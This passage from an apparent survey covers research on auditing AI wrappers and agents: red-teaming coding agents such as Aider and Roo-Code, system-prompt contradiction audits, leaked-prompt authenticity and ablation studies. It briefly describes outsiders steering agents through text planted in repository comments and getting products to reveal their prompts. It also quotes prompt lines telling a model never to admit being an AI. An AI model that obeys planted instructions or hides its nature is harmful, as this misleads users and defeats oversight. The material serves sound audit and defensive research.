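Precision was much worse. On OpenClaw's full code from June 2026, Semgrep and CodeQL with the added rules gave 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 from each tool and found that 3 from each were correct, a precision of 12%. Because the reviewer checked only 50 warnings in total, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. At five minutes per warning, checking Semgrep's warnings alone would take about 290 hours.

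Many false alarms came from rules written on the assumption that a variable's name shows where its contents came from. A rule that looks for names such as `input` or `filename` will match many variables that hold trusted values. The six correct warnings came from six different, narrow rules, so an auditor with limited time should probably start with rules of that kind.

### Loops without a limit

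*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that finds loops in agents that could repeat model calls or other costly steps indefinitely. It turns each project into a graph of loops, model calls, tool calls and changes to stored data. The graph includes links that only the framework creates, the framework being the library that a developer builds an agent on. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it later, so no line of the project's own code calls it. Loops are normal in agents, so IAL-Scan keeps only the cycles in the graph that repeat something costly or keep adding data, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

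In the open-source project Bisheng, a loop continued for as long as the model returned tool calls. The code contained a `break` statement, but it exited only an inner loop and so did not limit the outer one. A virtual assistant from NVIDIA queried the model again whenever its reply was empty or malformed, adding another message to the conversation each time. It had no limit on retries, presumably because its developers expected a usable reply within a few attempts.

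Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects that use eight common frameworks. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model, GPT-5.5, filtered down to 74. Two reviewers confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects, for a precision of 92%. Without the model's filtering, precision would have been 20%. In each of the six false alarms, the tool had missed an existing limit, such as a framework's default setting.

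The affected projects are fewer than 1% of those scanned. This could mean that most developers set limits, but the number of loops the tool missed is unknown. When the researchers reviewed 239 places that only two comparison methods had flagged, they found seven more unlimited loops. The graph analysis gave the same 340 candidates every time, but the language model's filtering varied, and on two repeat runs it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The reviewers confirmed the loops by reading code, which does not show whether any loop has ever run out of control.

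### Whether a warning can come true

A line of code flagged by static analysis may never run with dangerous input, or another part of the agent may block the action. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested suspected flaws in running copies of five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. They first built a graph of each agent's components, marking suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards. They used these graphs to derive 70 paths leading from content an outsider could supply to a sensitive action. They then red-teamed each agent with realistic tasks of up to five turns and checked whether a security violation occurred.

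They confirmed 44 vulnerabilities this way, equal to 63% of the number of paths. Twelve now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One is in Aider, which asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but no code checked whether the address belonged to an internal machine that outsiders should not be able to reach. The confirmation step relied on the assumption that a user who agrees has also judged where the address leads.

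Lv and colleagues also ran Agent Audit on two agents and counted only the findings they could validate. Agent Audit had three in Aider and none in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, while AgentLens had eight and eleven. In some of its false alarms, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. This comparison comes from the makers of a rival tool, but it gives reason to doubt that Agent Audit's 87% precision carries over from its benchmark to real projects.

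Failing to trigger a suspected flaw does not prove that the agent is safe, since a different conversation might trigger it. AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model that AgentLens uses, found at most two of the 20 alone.

Some of the confirmed flaws depend on the model's weights as well as the code. In two of the published Roo-Code cases, text that an outsider puts in a repository's documentation or code comments can steer the agent. An auditor can establish from the code that nothing separates this text from trusted instructions, but must run the agent to see whether the model follows it. The next model update could change the result in either direction.

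### Defects that need no attacker

Many hidden assumptions cause failures without anyone attacking the system. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They counted only problems that a developer could reduce by changing how the parts interact, without altering the model or outside libraries. They sorted the 546 defects they found into 18 types, and 77% of the applications had defects of more than three types.

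| Premise in the code | Application | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every text file uses the UTF-8 encoding | Auto-GPT | A file in another encoding caused an error |
| A PDF contains readable text | PDF-ChatBot | The application treated scanned documents as empty |
| The model returns valid JSON, a structured data format | h2oGPT | Replies in another format caused decoding failures |
| Documents with the same topic labels are the same document | Webui | A new document overwrote an older one |
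| A local model needs no internet, and neither does the code that calls it | Chatchat | Requests failed when the computer was offline |

Of all 100 applications, 85% built prompts that exceeded the context limit and 83% did not check the format of what they sent to the model. These were the most common defects. The applications date from May 2024, and some of the problems have probably become rarer because newer models accept longer texts and many can read scanned pages. But a wrong assumption about text encoding would cause the same error with any model.

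The researchers compiled this list manually. They started from more than 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320 as reports of real defects, and then searched all the applications for similar defects, which took about eight person-months. An auditor could turn some of the results into rules, such as one that flags code that opens a file as UTF-8 without handling decoding errors, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

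### What a rule cannot find

A rule finds only the pattern it describes, and some assumptions have no such pattern because the faulty code looks the same as correct code. Incomplete blocklists are an example, and they were among ClawAudit's weakest results. To notice a missing entry, an auditor needs a separate statement of what the list should contain. No rule about code will reveal that the French phrases are missing from the refund assistant's blocklist unless somebody has first written down that the shop serves customers who speak French.

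The code also does not show whether a premise about the outside world is true. The comment on line 13 became false at the launch, though its text did not change. To discover that, someone has to check with the payment service or look at where the money went.

The 300-token limit on replies is easier to audit. Serving software usually reports whether a reply stopped because it reached the limit, so an auditor can search for code that never checks this. Static analysis of the wrapper cannot find the learned assumption that prices are in US dollars. The instruction to treat a silent command as successful is an English sentence, so finding it requires rules about prompt text instead of syntax trees.

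### Inferring assumptions from observed runs

A tool can identify possible assumptions by monitoring the system as it runs, without being given patterns to search for. An invariant is a property that always holds at a certain point in a program. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) noted that programmers usually leave invariants unstated. Their paper, *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, presents Daikon, a tool for inferring them.

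Daikon adds code to a program to record the values of chosen variables, then runs the program on a set of tests. It checks these values against a long list of possible properties, discards any that an observation contradicts, and reports the rest if they have held for enough observations. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples such as a variable being constant (x = a), never being zero (x ≠ 0) or staying within a range (a ≤ x ≤ b). A developer can turn a reported property into a check that runs with the program.

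The quality of the results depends on the tests, because a property that no test breaks will survive even if it is not generally true. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, addressed this by passing the properties Daikon proposed to a static tool, which tries to prove that they hold in every possible run. This works for properties that follow from the code, but not for premises about customers or outside services.

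Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, applied the same idea to the software that trains models, which is not part of a deployed wrapper but can also fail without any visible error. Their slides describe the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight language model, on 384 graphics processors. Weights that should have stayed the same across processors drifted apart while the usual measure of progress looked normal. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and fix it.

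Their tool, TrainCheck, infers invariants from tutorial programs and checks them during other training runs. In a test on 20 reproduced real errors, it detected 18 within a single training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. The method suits training because some properties, such as copies of the same weights staying equal, should hold whatever data the model is learning from. A deployed assistant's customers and orders can change for good reasons, so a change in them need not be an error.

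Suppose the refund shop had recorded four values for every refund before it opened in Canada. Three of the records might look like this:

| | Order total | Refund | Order currency | Refund currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60 | 40 | USD | USD |
| Run 2 | 25 | 25 | USD | USD |
| Run 3 | 110 | 30 | USD | USD |

The first record rules out the property that the refund always equals the order total. All three records fit the property that the refund is always between 25 and 40, but a few more runs would probably rule it out. Two other properties could hold across thousands of runs: the order currency is always US dollars, and the refund currency always matches the order currency.

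The customer in Toronto paid 40 Canadian dollars and received 40 US dollars, which breaks both properties. A check for either property would have stopped her refund, but the check on the order currency would also have stopped every correct refund to a Canadian customer. All the US records fit both properties, so someone who knows that the shop has opened in Canada has to decide which property to keep.

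## Reading system prompts as documents

Software that checks code for errors treats a system prompt as a block of quoted text, so it doesn't warn when two sentences in the prompt contradict each other. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) tried to build the missing checks and applied them to the prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (1,490 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298 lines) and Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines). The companies distribute these prompts, or the code that assembles them, with their software. Mason published the results in March 2026 and corrected several claims about the method in October.

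### Comparing instructions in pairs

Mason began by splitting Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelling them by hand. The labels give each block's level in the system, category (such as security or workflow), scope (the topics or tools it governs) and force (mandate, prohibition, guidance or information).

Five rules then describe how two blocks can interfere with each other. One block can require what the other prohibits. The blocks can repeat each other, either exactly or in different words. Their priorities can be unclear, and their instructions can have unstated dependencies on one another. Ordinary code can apply the rules about exact repetition and priorities, but the other three need a language model to compare the two texts.

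Checking every block against every block under every rule takes 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks. This counts each pair twice and also pairs each block with itself. Counting each pair of different blocks once would give (56 × 55 / 2) × 5 = 7,700. Mason used the labels to filter out irrelevant pairs. The contradiction rule, for example, applies only to pairs that share a scope and differ in force. The filters left 100 to 200 relevant pairs, about 1% of the original figure.

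Mason describes this search as exhaustive for any fault that has a rule, but that depends on the labels being complete. If the person labelling the blocks misses that a passage about saving code also governs the to-do list, the filter discards the pair and no rule is applied to it.

The analysis identified 21 patterns: 4 direct contradictions, 13 overlaps in scope, 2 unclear priorities and 2 unstated dependencies. All four contradictions involve TodoWrite, a tool Claude Code uses to keep a task list. Two passages require the model to use it always or very frequently, while the instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes) and for opening a pull request (proposing changes to colleagues) both forbid it. Each passage conflicts with both sets of instructions, which makes four contradictions, though a reader might count them as one.

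Mason rates all four as critical, meaning they are structurally guaranteed to cause incorrect behaviour. That seems too strong, because a model could reasonably treat the ban as an exception to the general rule, as a person probably would.

Mason rates 14 of the 21 patterns as minor. For instance, the rule that the agent must read a file before editing it appears in three places, with slightly different wording. The three versions agree now, but someone could easily change one and forget the others.

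According to Mason, a program could detect 20 of the 21 patterns from scope and force alone, without semantic reasoning. It would still need the labels, and a person who understood the text had to supply them. The paper is inconsistent about which pattern is the exception. In the main text, it is a conflict in plan mode, where one rule restricts the file-editing tools and another forbids editing files through the command line instead. In the full list of patterns, that conflict is marked as detectable, and the exception is a clash between being concise and maintaining a to-do list.

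### Open-ended reading by several models

To find faults that no rule covers, Mason also gave the prompts to a series of language models, with the deliberately vague instruction to read carefully and note anything interesting. Each later model also received all the earlier findings, a list of unexplored areas, and an instruction not to repeat those findings. The models rated their own findings from "curious" to "alarming" and voted on whether it would be worthwhile to have another model read the prompts.

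| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that read the prompt | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Findings | 116 | 15 | 21 |
| Findings rated "alarming" | 12 | 0 | 2 |

The 152 findings cost $0.27 in total, excluding one model that Mason used through a subscription. Some are trivial, such as a heading in Codex's prompt with no text under it. Others describe instructions that no model could follow. For example, one rule in Gemini CLI's prompt requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call, while another limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids narrating tool use, so a model that makes several tool calls will break at least one of them.

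A prompt can mislead an auditor who reads it without the surrounding code. Claude Code's prompt appears to allow an endless chain of agents, because the agents it starts also have the tool for starting agents. Mason notes that other mechanisms control the chain's depth.

Gemini CLI lets users save preferences with a tool called `save_memory`. When a conversation grows too long, a separate prompt tells a model to condense it into a fixed form, which then becomes "the agent's only memory". The tool and the prompt each look correct alone, but the form has no field for saved preferences. Mason concludes that any saved preference is certain to disappear when the conversation is condensed. This finding inspired the missing field in the refund assistant's summariser.

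Mason calls this finding independently confirmed because Google had filed and fixed a bug in the same summariser, but that bug was an infinite loop. Google's fix, in January 2026, reordered the steps and shortened overlong text but left the form unchanged. This confirms that the summariser had faults, but not that any user lost a preference. If other code keeps the preferences in a file and adds them back after each summary, the missing field does no harm. Testing this would require saving a preference, holding a long conversation and checking whether the preference was kept, which Mason does not report doing.

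### The corrections of October 2026

Language models can invent findings, and the first version of the paper claimed two safeguards against this, one of which was human review of every finding. Mason had read the findings while sorting them into groups but had not recorded whether each was correct, so nobody can calculate what share of the 152 findings were correct. This matters because plausible warnings are often wrong. For example, most of the ClawAudit warnings that a reviewer checked were wrong.

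The other claimed safeguard was that several models had confirmed the findings. They could not have, because Mason had told them not to repeat one another. That instruction also undermines a claim Mason had presented as a main result, that different models notice different kinds of fault. Kimi K2.5, for example, concentrated on wasted resources, but Mason had told it to look where earlier models had not. Running one model several times under the same instructions would show how much of the variety came from the models. Mason had not done this, although it would have cost less than a dollar, and now presents the claim as a hypothesis.

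The first version also stated that reading stopped only after three models in a row had voted to stop. This was true only for Claude Code. For the other two prompts, Mason stopped at the first vote to stop. Doing the same with Claude Code would have ended the reading after the eighth model and missed 22 of the 116 findings. Codex's low total is therefore weak evidence for Mason's description of its prompt as the cleanest of the three.

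Mason also linked the faults to how each company builds its prompt. Claude Code's single long document contained contradictions between sections, Gemini CLI's modules had faults where they met, and Codex's short, flat prompt had few serious problems. The connection may well be real, but one prompt of each type can't establish it. The longest prompt also had the most readers, and Mason assembled Gemini CLI's prompt with every optional feature switched on, so some of its rules may never appear together in a real session.

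Mason also did not test whether any of these conflicts changes what an agent does. The paper cites experiments on the instruction files that developers keep with their code, but those files are not system prompts.

Mason argues that a model carrying out contradictory instructions cannot also detect the contradiction, because it smooths over the conflict to continue. *ConInstruct* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It found that language models, particularly proprietary ones, were good at detecting conflicting instructions, and it considered separately whether they tell the user about a conflict while responding. For finding contradictions, the model's task may therefore matter more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6, made by the same company as Claude Code, was the first model to read Claude Code's prompt for Mason, and it reported structural contradictions.

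### Comparing two versions by their structure

An ordinary text comparison can make a reformatted prompt look entirely new. Mason's program turns each version into a tree of sections, paragraphs, lists and other parts. It gives each part two fingerprints, one for its position (its type, its depth in the tree and its place among its neighbours) and one for its words. It counts a part as modified if only its words changed, as moved if only its position changed, and as added or removed if neither fingerprint has a match in the other version.

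Suppose the refund shop moves the sentence "Never refund more than the order total" into a new section. The program reports a move, which a reviewer can approve quickly. If someone also changes "Never" to "Avoid", neither fingerprint matches, so the program reports a removal and an addition. The reviewer then has to notice that the two sentences are related and that the new one is weaker.

Mason compared versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71 of Claude Code's prompt. The number of sections rose from 0 to 12, and a new set of instructions about memory made up a quarter of the later version. Tool descriptions fell from 35% of the prompt to 13%, because Anthropic had moved them into a separate part of the request to the model.

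That move matters to auditors because at least nine of the 21 patterns in the earlier version involve both a general rule and a tool's own description. An auditor who reads only the text of the newer prompt would miss such overlaps, even though the model still receives both parts.

In 49 Claude Code sessions recorded over five days, only the system prompt's section on the user's environment, which includes the date and current folder, differed between sessions of the same version. An auditor could therefore review most of the prompt once per release.

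### Auditing prompts on behalf of users

A consistent prompt can still tell a model to mislead people. For their AISPA audit, Lin and colleagues searched 88 commercial AI products for instructions that help or harm users. The line about silent commands in the refund assistant's prompt comes from this audit. They used eight dimensions: transparency about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user agency, handling of unsafe requests, harm prevention, and fairness.

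Auditors mark each span, usually one sentence, as protective (+1) or problematic (−1) on every dimension that applies, so one span can produce several entries. For example, "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" is problematic for transparency. Auditors ignore instructions that the product needs to function, unless they include a clause that affects users' safety or rights.

Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed spans, with instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then accepted or rejected its proposals and could add spans it had missed. Three experts reviewed what remained and kept a problematic label only if all three agreed.

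Before the main work, all six annotators labelled the same 20 spans, and their average pairwise agreement was 0.933. Each then worked alone on a share of the prompts. In the final data, 97% of labels were protective. If the 20 spans had a similar mix, they probably included at most one problematic label. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether annotators agree on problematic labels, which matter most to a company's reputation.

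The size of the audit is also unclear. The abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the body reports 2,420 entries from 1,818 spans, plus 44 entries that the experts set aside. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Of the 2,420 entries, 2,346 were protective and 74 problematic. At least one problematic entry appeared in 34 of the 88 products (38.6%), and 21 products had protective instructions on all eight dimensions. The most common problems concerned user agency, often because a prompt instructed an agent to carry out its plan without first asking the user. Mason found the same tension in all three coding prompts, which instructed the agent both to persist until the task was done and to ask before acting. People who use coding agents may want fewer questions, so not every such instruction necessarily works against them.

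Lin and colleagues report that prompts have become more protective, with the average number of protective entries per product rising from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. But prompts grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000 in the same period, so the number of protective entries per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3. Counting entries also favours companies that write long prompts. Anthropic ranked first, with 62.3 protective entries per product and 0.1 problematic ones, but the researchers had used an Anthropic model to propose the candidate entries. Repeating that step with another company's model would have shown whether the choice of model affected the ranking.

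The lack of a protective instruction in a system prompt is weak evidence that the system lacks that protection. Only about 60% of the prompts had protective instructions for unsafe requests, but a model trained to refuse such requests may not need them.

### The grey area

The 44 entries set aside came from 29 spans in 15 products. The experts considered these spans risky but not clearly problematic. Some encouraged the model to imitate a human, and others fostered emotional attachment, let users override the default behaviour, or loosened limits on political or sexual content. If all of these spans counted as problematic, between 39% and 56% of products would have a problem, depending on how many of the 15 were already among the 34 counted as problematic.

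The boundary is hard to apply consistently. Lin and colleagues give an instruction containing the line "I never close a conversation with my answer" as an example of a clearly problematic one, yet they put "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" in the grey area. The first example also tells the model to change the subject without being asked, which may explain the difference, but the second tells it not to suggest that the user return later. Another panel could easily have reversed the two decisions.

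Mason and Lin and colleagues were looking for different faults, so a prompt can pass one audit and fail the other. These invented instructions show how:

| Instruction | Check for consistency | Audit on behalf of users |
|---|---|---|
| "Always keep a to-do list" in one section, "never keep one" in another | Reports a contradiction | Probably ignores it as part of how the product works |
| "Never admit to being an AI", stated once | Finds nothing wrong | Reports a problem |
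| "Refunds follow saved preferences", when the summariser drops them | Reports a fault only if the auditor also reads the summariser's prompt | May count it as protective |
| "All our prices are in US dollars", after the shop opens in Canada | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong |

Only someone who knows about the shop can find the error in the last line, as with the outdated comment in the shop's settings file.

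### Whether the prompts are authentic and current

Mason could take prompts from the companies' own software, but Lin and colleagues relied on six public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. People had obtained many of these prompts by getting a product to reveal its instructions, and a model may invent instructions when asked for them. The collections' maintainers said they repeat the extraction in separate conversations and check that the results match. This should catch random invention, but not a passage that the model leaves out every time.

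Lin and colleagues also compared each prompt with versions of the same product's prompt in the other collections. They measured overlap as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart in another collection, and 22 of those overlapped with it by more than 70%. The other 38 had no counterpart, so confidence in their authenticity depends on the maintainers' checks.

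Low overlap between two copies of a prompt does not show that either is fake. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt has 102,000 characters, and another, which includes full tool descriptions, has 237,000. Even if the longer copy contained all of the shorter one, the overlap would be 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or about 60%. High overlap is weaker evidence that a prompt is real than it seems, because one collection may have copied from another.

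Comparing leaked prompts with ones the company has published is a better test of whether the leaks are genuine. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five prompts published by Anthropic with leaked versions for the same models. In four of the five pairs, the leaked text contained 76% to 94% of the published text's five-word sequences. In the fifth, for Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%. This is good evidence that most of these leaks are broadly genuine, but it covers only one company.

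The published versions also omit much of the text in the leaked ones. They averaged 3,080 words against 20,215, and most of the difference was in instructions about tools. Safety policy made up about 35% of the published text and 9% of the leaked text. These shares are rough, because they come from a simple classifier that was right on 35 of 48 test passages. Still, an auditor who reads only the published version would be misled about what the model receives.

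An authentic prompt may also be out of date. Lin and colleagues' collection goes back to 2024, and they acknowledge that companies may have changed the prompts since then, so their results describe what products contained when someone captured the text.

### The dispute over access

Auditors would have fewer doubts about authenticity if companies showed them the prompts. Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can inspect or constrain. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, examines two examples, a US executive order on "woke AI" in federal agencies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the 287 research papers it reviews make contradictory claims about how well system prompts control a model, so access to the text does not guarantee control over what the system does.

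According to Neumann and colleagues, companies keep their prompts secret to protect their designs and to make their safeguards harder to evade. For example, if the refund shop's prompt lists the signs of a fraudulent claim, publishing it would show fraudsters which signs to avoid. Leaks weaken this argument, since Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 prompts from 62 companies. But a leak may be incomplete or old, and extracting a prompt takes effort, so secrecy can still slow attackers. It also keeps the text from ordinary users, who are less likely to look for leaks.

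The programmer Simon Willison argues on his blog for publishing system prompts. In August 2025 he asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface, without giving it any instructions. It answered correctly, which suggested that OpenAI was adding hidden text to his request. Another user extracted what appeared to be that text, which set wordiness at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm that it was genuine, and wrote that he wanted to know "everything that is being fed into the model". A developer who doesn't know about such a setting could spend days adjusting a prompt to fix short replies caused by a hidden instruction.

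Publishing prompts also lets outsiders compare versions. Willison turned Anthropic's archive of published prompts into a series of dated files and used them to write notes on what had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In 2026 he described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products. But a published prompt can be incomplete, as Anthropic's are, or differ from the one the product uses. xAI blamed a July 2025 incident on instructions that were missing from the prompts it had published.

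Users seem to favour disclosure, with reservations. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey of 109 English-speaking users, of whom 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Yet 72.5% accepted security risks as a valid argument against disclosure. Lin and colleagues cite the survey as showing that nearly 90% of users "demand greater transparency", but that figure includes those who said it depended. The sample was also unusually well informed, since only 11.9% had been unaware that system prompts exist.

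Respondents differed on what companies should show them. The full prompt was the most popular format (27.0%), followed by a summary (22.8%). Neumann and colleagues suggest offering both, with a short guide for most users and the details in the settings. A summary might be enough for someone who wants to know a product's priorities, but it wouldn't work for Mason's kind of audit, because contradictions depend on the exact wording.

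Lin and colleagues propose confidential review as a compromise. A company would submit its prompt to independent auditors before release, and the public would see whether the prompt had passed but not its text. Unlike leaks or Anthropic's published versions, this could give auditors the complete and current prompt, including tool descriptions, without helping attackers.

The auditors would first have to settle the grey area, and a certificate would cover only the version they read. A company can change its prompt the day after passing, so it would have to resubmit every significant edit. Confidential review would also do little for developers like Willison. The refund shop could learn that its provider's hidden instructions had passed an audit and still not know that one of them conflicts with the shop's own prompt, because finding the conflict requires reading both.

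## Experiments that change one part at a time

A close reading of a wrapper can reveal that two instructions conflict, but not how much the conflict matters. An auditor can find out through ablation, which means removing one component or line and measuring what changes. The auditor runs the same tasks with and without it, keeping the model version and all other settings the same. Anthropic and xAI have both used ablation to trace failures in deployed systems to particular prompt lines.

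Two related experiments also keep the model fixed. Substitution changes a setting, for example by raising the refund assistant's reply limit from 300 tokens to 1,000. A wrapper swap replaces most of the software around the model at once.

All three depend on which tasks the auditor chooses. The refund assistant's instruction to treat a silent command as successful does no harm while the payment service is working. If every refund in the test set goes through, removing the instruction will appear to change nothing. To see its effect, the auditor has to include a task in which the service fails silently, which requires already suspecting that silence may not mean success.

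Sometimes the test tasks happen to include a case that exposes a hidden assumption. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tests agents that query databases, with and without hints about faults in the data. Removing the hints sometimes lowered accuracy, as one would expect, and sometimes raised it. On one query, an agent had the right answer but reported a wrong one because of a hint about corrupted data, which applied to other queries on the same dataset. Without the hints, the agent answered correctly in two of five trials. Anyone who supplies such hints assumes that a warning about the dataset won't mislead the agent on queries that don't need it.

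### How many tasks a comparison needs

A model's results vary from run to run, so a small difference may be chance. Suppose the refund assistant handles 70% of tasks correctly, and an auditor wants to know whether deleting a line lowers this to 67%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version (or "arm") is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

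Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the test's power). For success rates of 0.70 and 0.67, n is about 3,800 tasks per arm. With 300 tasks per arm, the auditor could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points or more.

Running the same tasks in both arms is much cheaper, because most tasks give the same result both times and add no noise to the comparison. Suppose that deleting the line makes 6% of tasks fail that used to succeed and 3% succeed that used to fail. The net fall is still 3 points, but only 9% of tasks changed:

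n = [1.96 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √(0.09 − 0.03²)]² / 0.03² ≈ 780

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the tasks whose results changed, here about 47 losses and 23 gains. Pairing saves fewer tasks when more results change. If 15% of tasks were lost and 12% gained, detecting the same 3-point fall would take about 2,350 tasks.

If an auditor runs 100 tasks ten times each, the repeats average out the model's randomness, but they still cover only 100 situations. The auditor would need to add tasks to cover more.

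### Removing instruction files

Many developers keep a file of instructions for coding agents alongside their code, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that these files improve agents' work. It used four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each combination attempted every task once with no file and once with a file written by a model. On CTXBench, a new set of tasks from less popular projects, each also attempted every task once with the developers' own file. The table gives averages over the four combinations.

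| | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| Success, CTXBench (138 tasks) | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Change in cost, SWE-bench Lite | – | +20% | – |
| Change in cost, CTXBench | – | +23% | +19% |

Neither kind of file significantly changed the success rate compared with no file, but both significantly raised the cost. The success rate was 4.2 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The paper gives this gap as 7%, which is a relative figure.

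A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a useful effect. The paper's p-values imply a standard error of about 2 points for the CTXBench comparisons, so the developers' files might plausibly raise success by as much as 6 points or lower it by as much as 1. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may use the files differently.

The agents did follow the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the extra cost. Many instruction files contain an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help agents reach the files relevant to the task sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although the wrapper had already put it in the model's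 input.

Gloaguen and colleagues then removed one category of instruction at a time from the model-written files and reran the tasks with GPT-5.2. Removing the instructions on testing cut cost by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Without the overview, the agent solved 86 CTXBench tasks instead of 94, but with only 138 tasks, that difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.15).

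A second study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), deleted AGENTS.md from the project folder in every condition and supplied the text separately, so that agents in the "no file" condition could not find it. It also compared giving the agent the whole file with letting it retrieve passages. For most projects, however, the passages came from a broader, automatically generated wiki, so the content changed along with the delivery method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to the software around coding agents, lists the results of both studies as null or conflicting.

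### Moving information between prompts

A wrapper may hold facts about the user, such as a saved profile, and the developer must choose whether to put them in the system prompt or in the user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice makes a difference, using six models from 2024 and 50 demographic descriptions, such as "socialist" or "Christian".

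In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to a user from each group. A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative scores across the 50 audiences, then averaged the gaps. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the system prompt identified the user, by between 0.06 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) and 0.34 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference.

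In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, this is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Four cases make six pairs, and only B and C changed places, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. With every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, rankings moved further from those given to an unidentified user when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

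The experiment changed the wording as well as the position. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt stated the user's identity and instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a hostile description of centrists to a user identified as a socialist. Running both wordings in both positions would separate the effect of wording from the effect of position.

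The paper's error bars show variation between demographic groups and are not significance tests. Neumann and colleagues have good evidence that the two complete set-ups behave differently, but much weaker evidence that position is the reason. A developer still shouldn't treat the two set-ups as interchangeable.

### Swapping the wrapper

The largest wrapper effect reported in these studies comes from a benchmark, not a deployed product. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark measures how efficiently a model uses its moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% in one wrapper and 99.9% in another.

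The Standard wrapper is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different settings for reasoning effort (max and high), so the full results give a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
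|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The wrapper's effect is 81 points at low reasoning effort and 36 at max. Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard wrapper but less than 1 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are already near 100%. An auditor who tested reasoning effort only in the Provider Adapter would conclude that it hardly matters.

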